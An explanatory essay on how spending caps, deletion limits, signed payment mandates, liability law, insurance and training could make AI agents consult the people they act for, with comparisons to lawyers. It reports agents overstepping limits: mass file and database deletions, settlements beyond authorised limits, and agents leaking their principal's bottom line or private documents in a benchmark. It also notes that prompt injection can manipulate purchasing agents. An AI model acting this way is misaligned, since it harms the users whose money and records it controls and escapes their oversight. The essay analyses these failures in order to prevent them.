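Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks used leftover test data to quote prices. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for trying only to prevent "the exact problem at hand" instead of asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

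### Limits that an AI agent cannot change

The same kind of control would work for an agent on the shared drive. The company could let it delete files only in certain folders, and no more than 500 a day. The storage system would count the deletions and block any more that day. The Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would have reached that limit in about one second, whether or not its user was watching.

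A list of permitted recipients sets a similar limit on an agent that sends messages. If the agent can email only the company's accountants, it can't send customer invoices to a stranger, even if the attachment's name looks harmless.

Unlike the classifier in auto mode, a limit like this involves no judgement about what the user meant. That makes it predictable but blunt, since it will block the 501st worthless duplicate as readily as the only copy of a contract. It also has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit the file containing its spending limit can raise the limit. Rule 15c3-5 similarly keeps a broker's financial limits out of its customers' control.

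### When every purchase is within the limit

Suppose a company lets an agent order office supplies from approved suppliers, up to $500 an order. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a supplier's website stops sending confirmations. The agent treats each missing confirmation as a failed order and reorders the same $450 box of printer toner every five minutes. By 8 a.m. on Monday it has placed 744 orders and spent $334,800. Each order was under $500, from an approved supplier, for something the company often buys.

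A monthly budget of $10,000 adds a second test:

spending so far + this order ≤ $10,000

If the agent has spent nothing else that month, the first 22 orders come to $9,900. The 23rd would bring the total to $10,350, so the payment system rejects it at 7.50 p.m. The company has lost at most $9,900, though that is nearly its whole monthly budget.

A limit of $1,000 an hour would block the third order, at 6.10 p.m., after the agent had spent $900. But if the agent could start again at 7 p.m., it would buy two more boxes every hour and use up the monthly budget shortly after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Reaching the hourly limit should therefore halt the agent until a person restarts it.

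The total has to include everything that draws on the same money. If the company runs five such agents, each with a $10,000 budget, it has allowed them to spend $50,000. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises brokers that rely on several stand-alone controls without considering them together.

It is also easy to reset a spending total by accident. Dakota, a company whose software lets agents make payments, used to count spending separately under each permission. Changing a limit meant cancelling the old permission and creating a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Spending now carries over, so if an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and the limit rises to 20,000, it has 11,000 left. Dakota also counts payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet made, because otherwise the agent could promise the same money twice.

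A company must also decide what happens when an agent reaches a limit. FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee reviews and releases it. With a soft block on the toner, the manager would have to confirm that she wanted a third box in ten minutes. She can do that without technical knowledge, and such questions should be rare enough for her to read them unless the company sets the limits too low. If she raises a limit for one busy week, the system should lower it again automatically. FINRA found that some firms had no adequate procedure for this.

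### Buying something while the buyer is away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. Google introduced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure sign-in standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. One mandate describes the goods and goes to the merchant, while the other covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it.

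Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final basket and approves it. A user who will be away instead signs "open" mandates, which set conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet. Before she signs, the agent must repeat back its understanding of her request, and she confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs mandates for that purchase and presents them with hers. The merchant checks the basket against her conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the amount and the payee. Ordinary code must make these checks, because a language model might get them wrong.

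In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a buyer authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one merchant, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent pays $199. If a request is vaguer and the merchant isn't sure of meeting it, the merchant can make the buyer come back and confirm.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent might still choose a bad product, but the conditions limit how much the buyer can lose. The limit depends on which conditions she signs. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has separate conditions for the size of a single payment ("Amount Range") and the total ("Budget"). A reusable mandate that allows on-demand purchases of up to $500 each has no overall limit unless it also includes a budget or a maximum number of purchases.

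Developers can also get the units wrong. The documentation defines the amount range in cents, so the $200 limit on the sneakers appears as 20000. But another of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000.

Under another AP2 rule, an agent that has used a mandate for a purchase may not use it again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. A missing confirmation is not such a receipt, so the rule would have required the agent buying toner to stop after one box. But the rule binds only the agent's own software, and although payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, AP2 doesn't require them to.

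The signed mandates also provide evidence if the buyer later disputes a purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that such a record doesn't help when the agent buys something the buyer didn't approve. AP2 leaves resolving disputes to others. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which develops technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised.

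### Do agents keep to the limits they are given?

Payment companies would have less need to check mandates if agents reliably followed their instructions. Liu (2026) tested whether they do in *Faithful Delegates?*, using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations in which an agent represents a consumer. In one, a man called Ethan has a $5,450 hospital bill. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less without asking him, must ask about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and may never agree to more. It must also ask before sharing his payslips.

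Liu ran 17 models through 1,435 scenarios each. Depending on the model, the agent accepted a deal it should have asked about, or shared a protected document without approval, in 2 to 23 per cent of scenarios. It agreed to terms beyond the absolute limit in 1 to 26 per cent. The first range understates how often the agents failed to ask when they should have, because in many scenarios they never needed to ask. For example, only 28 per cent of the situations in the benchmark included a document that needed approval.

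In some scenarios the consumer tightened the limit partway through. After such a change, 13 per cent of the agreements that agents reached met the old limit but not the new one. Across all the models, agents broke at least one of the duties of loyalty, authority and confidentiality in 48 per cent of agreements.

Many of the agents also revealed their limit, the worst terms their principal would accept, to the other side. They did this in 2 to 80 per cent of scenarios, and the simulated opponent then offered exactly those terms. In a dispute with an internet provider, one agent asked for a $165 credit but said it would take $145 or more, and got $145. Setting limits in advance creates this risk. An agent that has to ask about every offer doesn't need to be told the limit, so it can work without having a limit to reveal.

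Liu then added a program that blocked unauthorised commitments by Qwen3.5-9B, which had ranked eighth of the 17 models. The agent's rate of exceeding its authority fell from 12 to 2 per cent, and it stopped agreeing to terms beyond the absolute limit. But the program didn't read the agent's messages, and the agent still disclosed private information in 57 per cent of scenarios, about the same as before. The share of scenarios it handled correctly in every respect rose only from 30 to 33 per cent, which could be chance.

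All 17 models were open-weight and most were fairly small, and Liu ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better, so the breach rates are a poor guide to current products. The result for the blocking program should apply more readily to newer models, because a program that rejects a settlement of $3,700 works the same way whichever model proposes it.

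### What a limit doesn't measure

A limit on a total can stop a failure that nobody predicted. An automatic limit on Knight's total positions would have stopped the router even if Knight's managers hadn't foreseen that Power Peg would start running again. The monthly budget likewise stops the toner orders whether the fault lies with the website, the agent or an attacker.

But someone still has to foresee each kind of harm the limits are meant to prevent. A budget limits spending, and a cap on deletions limits the number of files deleted. If the agent deletes the company's only copy of a thirty-year lease, it has used just one of its 500 deletions. The company could put the lease folder off limits afterwards, much as Knight added test data to its checklist.

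Limits set in advance can also become outdated before the agent acts. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Suppose the buyer signs this mandate on Monday, and on Wednesday the friend she planned to take breaks a leg. On Thursday the agent finds two tickets for $900 and buys them, as the mandate allows. A human assistant who had heard about the injury would have called her first. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces this risk, but a mandate for tickets may have to stay open for weeks until they go on sale.

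The buyer may not have thought much about the mandate. Someone who authorises $5,000 at any shop just to stop her agent's prompts is not much better informed than someone who clicks yes on the fiftieth prompt of the day. Her mistake also has a wider effect, because it allows every purchase that fits the mandate instead of a single action. In Yan's experiment, people who set general rules in advance blocked fewer of the agent's unrequested actions than people who answered every prompt.

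Still, a spending limit protects her even if she never thinks about it. She can't lose more than $5,000 under that mandate, whereas a permission prompt she doesn't read gives her no protection. This is a good reason for companies to make the default limits low and short-lived, since many users will never change them.

With a discretionary account, the broker's firm is another safeguard. It must accept the account before the broker can trade freely, and then keep checking whether the trading is excessive for that customer's means. In AP2, the merchant, which profits from the sale, checks only that a purchase fits the mandate. No role in AP2 includes asking whether someone with $6,000 in the bank should have signed a mandate for $5,000.

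## What happens to a lawyer, and to an AI agent, that fails to ask

Suppose someone deletes the only copy of a thirty-year lease from a company's shared drive without asking. The lease capped the rent, but the company can no longer prove this, so it overpays its landlord by $90,000 over the next few years. A lawyer who deleted the lease has a licence, savings and a reputation to lose, and may have insurance, but if an AI agent deleted it, the company has to find a person or another business to hold responsible.

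### What the lawyer risks

The company can complain to the state body that disciplines lawyers, which may ask her for an explanation and bring charges. Penalties range from a private warning to disbarment, the loss of her licence. Swisher's *The Right to (Human) Counsel* reports that poor communication with clients is among the most common ethical complaints about lawyers. But disciplinary bodies close most complaints without charging anyone.

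She would probably keep her licence after one careless deletion. The American Bar Association's standards for sanctions generally recommend a reprimand when a lawyer's carelessness injures a client, and reserve disbarment for worse conduct, such as a pattern of neglect that causes serious harm. A reprimand is embarrassing, but it wouldn't stop her from working or compensate the company.

To recover its $90,000, the company has to sue her for malpractice. It must prove that she owed it a duty, that she fell short of what a reasonably careful lawyer would have done, and that this caused a measurable loss. If her mistake was failing to ask, the company must also show how it would have answered, which is easy if everyone knew the lease mattered but harder if the finance director had spent months telling staff to get rid of old paper.

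A client who would have agreed if asked may have a good complaint about the lawyer's conduct but has no loss to recover. Homero Gonzalez would have had this problem if he had sued his lawyer, because nobody could show that a different judge would have picked a more favorable jury. Small losses are also hard to recover, because a client who has lost $5,000 may have to spend more than that on a lawsuit.

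In many states, clients convicted of a crime must also get the conviction overturned before they can win damages from their lawyers, and some states require them to prove their innocence as well. Oregon's Supreme Court adopted the first requirement in *Stevens v. Bispham* (1993). The usual argument for such rules is that a guilty client's punishment results from his crime, whatever his lawyer did. Under Oregon's rule, someone who pleaded guilty after the sort of hurried courtroom conversation that was normal in Mount Vernon could not win damages until he had undone the plea.

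### Oregon's compulsory insurance

Most American states let lawyers practise without malpractice insurance, so a client who wins a malpractice suit can struggle to collect the money. Oregon is an exception. As the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Who Qualifies for PLF Coverage?* explains, lawyers in private practice whose main office is in the state must buy cover from a fund created by the state bar. In 2026, a year's cover costs $3,500, with a discount for new lawyers. The fund pays up to $300,000 for all claims against a lawyer in one year, plus $75,000 for her defence. Lawyers who work for a government or in-house for a company are exempt.

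The $300,000 also has to cover any defence costs above the separate allowance, according to the fund's *Coverage Plan* page. If defending a claim costs $125,000, only $250,000 remains for the client. The limit was last raised in 1987, according to the fund's *The Case for Excess*. Prices have nearly tripled since then. Lawyers can buy more cover but don't have to.

The fund's *2023 Annual Report* is a rare record of claims in a state where nearly every private lawyer has insurance. The fund covered about 7,000 lawyers and received 628 new claims that year. Between 2019 and 2023 it closed 3,645 files and paid the claimant in 1,054 of them, or 29 per cent. The share rises to about 36 per cent if we exclude the roughly 690 files that involved no claim, only help for a lawyer who had to give evidence or hand over documents. The average claim closed in 2023 cost $22,956, of which about $10,300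 went to expenses such as defence lawyers, not to clients. The report sorts claims by area of law, not type of mistake, so it does not show how many involved a failure to consult.

The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *2026 PLF Primary Coverage Plan* (2026) excludes claims that arise from a knowing violation of the conduct rules, even if the lawyer meant no harm. A lawyer who forgets to ask about the lease may therefore have cover, while one who knows she should ask and decides not to has none. Her firm may still have cover if its managers neither took part in the violation nor knowingly let it pass. If the firm has no cover either, the company would have to collect from her personally.

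The plan also excludes destroyed property unless the loss seriously harms the lawyer's legal work. In one of its examples, a client's documents are lost or destroyed after the lawyer has finished the case, and the fund pays nothing. The company would have a better chance of payment if she had deleted the lease while representing it in a dispute with the landlord.

Compulsory insurance helps clients get paid, but it also makes lawyers less afraid of making a mistake. A lawyer who consults her clients carefully pays the same basic charge as one who rarely calls them, and neither pays a deductible on a covered claim. Lawyers still have some reason to worry, because the fund doesn't cover disciplinary proceedings.

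The fund also tries to fix mistakes before they turn into claims. It attempted 379 repairs between 2019 and 2023, and 337 succeeded. A repair cost $13,197 on average, compared with $23,122 for a claim. A client would usually prefer a repair to a lawsuit, much as Crane was better off getting PocketOS's database back than suing over its loss.

### Who pays when the agent deletes the lease

An AI agent owns nothing, so suing it would be pointless. The company using the agent could seek compensation from the agent's seller or the developer of the underlying model, but it may well bear the loss itself. If the agent harms someone else, the company may also have to compensate them. Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a Canadian airline that was held responsible for bad advice its customer service chatbot gave a passenger.

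The company's contract with the seller will probably limit what it can recover. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI and agency law, notes that providers' terms of service often cap their liability, require private arbitration and rule out group lawsuits. If the terms cap liability at one year's fees and the company pays $100 a month, it can recover at most $1,200 of its $90,000.

A lawyer usually can't do this. Model Rule 1.8(h) forbids her to limit her malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer advises the client on that agreement. For a client with a large loss, this difference may matter more than the agent's lack of a licence.

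PocketOS would have struggled to recover much money. Once Railway had restored the data, PocketOS's remaining losses were mostly a weekend of staff time and whatever the disruption cost its customers. Software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and similar business losses. Crane would also have had to prove who was responsible. Cursor's agent, Anthropic's model, Railway's system and PocketOS's own stray key had all played a part, and each company could have blamed the other three.

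Kolt calls this the "many hands problem" and suggests that courts and lawmakers could ask who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. By that test, Railway is the strongest candidate for responsibility in the PocketOS case. It could have delayed the deletion, as it already did for deletions made through its website, and it held the off-site copies. Cursor and Anthropic could have made the deletion less likely, but neither controlled the system that carried it out.

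### The dispute over agency law

Scholars disagree about whether the law of human agents can help with such cases. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this law fits AI agents badly because it assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product around it and the user who types the request. The user has no contract with most of the others.

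Cheong and colleagues also argue that liability cannot discipline an AI agent itself. The law makes a human agent loyal by putting her money, reputation and freedom at risk, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. In one case they cite, someone other than the owner asked an agent to do something with the owner's files. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner first, but carried out the request without doing so. A lawyer could make the same choice, but she would know what she might lose by it.

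Courts would also struggle to decide when an AI agent had been careless. They can judge a lawyer against other lawyers because licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases have set standards for competent work. AI agents have no comparable profession. Developers' benchmarks rank models, but a court couldn't tell from a high score whether a careful agent would have stopped to ask about the lease.

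Kolt accepts much of this. A developer could give an agent money so that a court could fine it, but then the agent would have a reason to put its own interests before the user's, which is the conflict that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because of incompetence rather than disloyalty. The threat of a fine would not stop an agent from mistaking a live database for a test copy.

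Even so, Kolt thinks agency law is a useful guide to when the people behind an AI agent should be liable. Under American agency law, a principal can be liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule could make a developer liable for selling an AI agent it had barely tested, or a company liable for letting one work unsupervised on customers' records. Kolt warns against copying the law unchanged, because a principal is normally less likely to be liable for an agent it doesn't control. Companies could then reduce their liability by supervising their AI agents less.

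Desai and Riedl don't want to apply agency law directly to AI agents either. They use it to identify harms that engineers should prevent through training and software limits. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to find references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, but her credit card company declines the payment, so nobody needs to decide whether the agent breached a duty.

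The scholars disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. None of them thinks that fining today's models would make those models behave, and all of them want the companies behind an agent to take some responsibility. For the duty to consult, Desai and Riedl's approach seems the most useful before anything goes wrong, because an engineer can build in a stop before permanent deletion without settling who is legally whose agent. It is less help to a company whose lease is already gone. Someone still has to work out who pays for that loss, and Cheong and colleagues are right that a law written for two parties gives little guidance.

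O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), would instead place legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them any rights, and would require developers to design agents that obey the law even when their principals tell them not to. They argue that the old objection, that computers cannot interpret laws written in ordinary language, no longer holds. They worry most about agents in government, where officials' legal immunity often makes lawsuits a weak safeguard.

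O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would cover only some failures to ask. A law-following agent should refuse to destroy records relevant to a lawsuit against the company, because destroying evidence can be a crime. But an agent that deletes a lease because it looks like an old draft has probably broken no criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues put the core of criminal, constitutional and injury law first and are unsure how much further the duties should go. A general duty to consult would have to be written before an agent could follow it.

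### Making companies pay

Lawmakers have begun to make it easier to sue the companies. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it. If the company with the lost lease sued, the defendant could no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but might well argue that the company should never have let the agent delete files.

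The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability. Cheong and colleagues also point to the directive's presumptions in favour of claimants, who often can't see how a system works. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

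But PocketOS and the company with the lease could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. It covers their destroyed data only if they did not use it for professional purposes. A family whose agent erases their photographs might have a claim, but a business that loses its customer database would have to rely on its contracts and ordinary national law.

Product law also handles faults better than disloyalty. The law firm ZwillGen, in *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), points out that a product can work as its maker intended and still act against the user's interests. An agent designed to ask fewer questions because questions annoy customers might be an example. ZwillGen suggests borrowing from American pension law, which imposes a duty of loyalty on any business with discretion over a pension plan's money, even without a direct contract with the pensioners. A developer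 whose agent controls a customer's savings would then owe the customer the same duty.

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a company responds to it differently from a lawyer. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 million a year in claims over files its agent deletes without asking, and to lose $10 million in sales if the agent stops to ask more often. It will make more money by paying the claims. A lawyer can also treat lawsuits as a cost of doing business, particularly if she pays a flat insurance charge, but she can't buy back her licence once a court has taken it away. A regulator with the power to halt sales could put similar pressure on a developer.

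### Insuring an agent's mistakes

A fund like Oregon's could in principle pay people whose AI agents cause losses. Suppose agents destroy something valuable in one of every 100,000 jobs, and the average loss is $20,000. A charge of 20 cents per job would cover the losses, but not the fund's running costs. The fund could also pay experts to recover deleted data, as Oregon's fund pays lawyers to repair mistakes.

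A lawyer who misunderstands a rule usually harms a handful of clients, but agents can all fail together. A faulty update could lead the same model to delete files for 5,000 customers in an afternoon. According to *What is Excess Coverage?*, published by Oregon's fund, related claims against several lawyers share a single maximum of $300,000, apart from defence allowances. *Oregon State Bar PLF v. Benfit* upheld that limit on claims by a group of investors who had sued two lawyers. Shared among 5,000 customers, $300,000 would come to $60 each. An insurer that promised more would have to keep enough money in reserve to pay thousands of claims at once.

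Some insurers would prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that they could add to general liability policies from January 2026. So a business can't assume that the policy that covers an employee's mistake will also cover an agent's. Keckley (2026), in *Survey Finds Legal Malpractice Claim Frequency Grew In 2025*, reports that lawyers' own insurers saw malpractice claims become more frequent for the first time in several years, amid worries about uncontrolled use of AI.

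### Training instead of punishment

If an agent can't fear a penalty, its developer can try to train it to ask anyway. This would be the closest substitute for a lawyer's conscience, provided the training carries over to situations the developer didn't think of. For example, an agent that has learned to ask before deleting files also needs to ask before changing a table in a way that would cancel a thousand bookings.

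Research at Anthropic suggests that whether a model misbehaves depends on how its developer trains it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from acting, this training cut a model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

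A developer who trains an agent on thousands of deletion prompts might therefore get one that handles those prompts very well but does less well in unfamiliar cases. Teaching the agent why people want to be consulted could work better in those cases. This is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical dilemmas, not the decision to stop and ask.

Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was less hopeful in a later 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that carried over and another that didn't. But a developer can't yet assume that an agent trained to ask in one setting will ask in all the others.

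### The jobs a licence does

A lawyer has to pass a test before she starts work, and a court can stop her from working if she proves unfit. While she practises, the fear of losing her licence gives her a reason to consult her clients, and in Oregon the licence also comes with insurance to compensate them. Liability and insurance can provide much of the same compensation when AI agents cause harm, if lawmakers stop companies from excluding liability in their contracts. Liability can also deter developers, though not the agents. Training may prevent some of the same mistakes that deterrence does, but it doesn't compensate anyone when it fails.

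An entry test for agents could be better than the bar exam, which checks whether a lawyer knows that she must consult her client but not whether she will do so when she is busy. A tester can put an agent under similar pressure thousands of times and see whether it asks. Swisher expects that an AI lawyer would have to pass millions of simulations before it could practise, and O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes role, such as one in government, to show first that it follows the law.

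The test would have to be large because, as Cheong and colleagues stress, the same agent can handle a task well once and badly the next time. Suppose an agent fails to ask in one case out of 1,000. A test of 100 cases would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, the tester would need about 3,000 cases. The cases would also have to resemble the agent's real work, and the tester would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model, whereas a lawyer normally takes the bar exam only once in each state.

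One customer can easily stop using an agent, but removing it for everyone is harder. If the company cancels its subscription after losing the lease, the same model will go on working for thousands of other customers, whereas a disbarred lawyer can't move on to the next client. Swisher suggests that an AI lawyer's punishments could include restricted use, deactivation or deletion. A developer can impose these everywhere at once on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Kolt also notes that shutting down an agent may be very costly once people depend on it for important work.

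Other businesses can also shut an agent out. Desai and Riedl expect shops and banks to refuse requests from an agent that causes too many returns and disputed payments. These refusals would not require a court or a regulator, and they would affect the developer quickly. This works for purchases because shops notice returns. But a storage company that receives a valid command to delete a lease cannot know that the agent should have asked first, and may never hear that anyone wanted the lease back.
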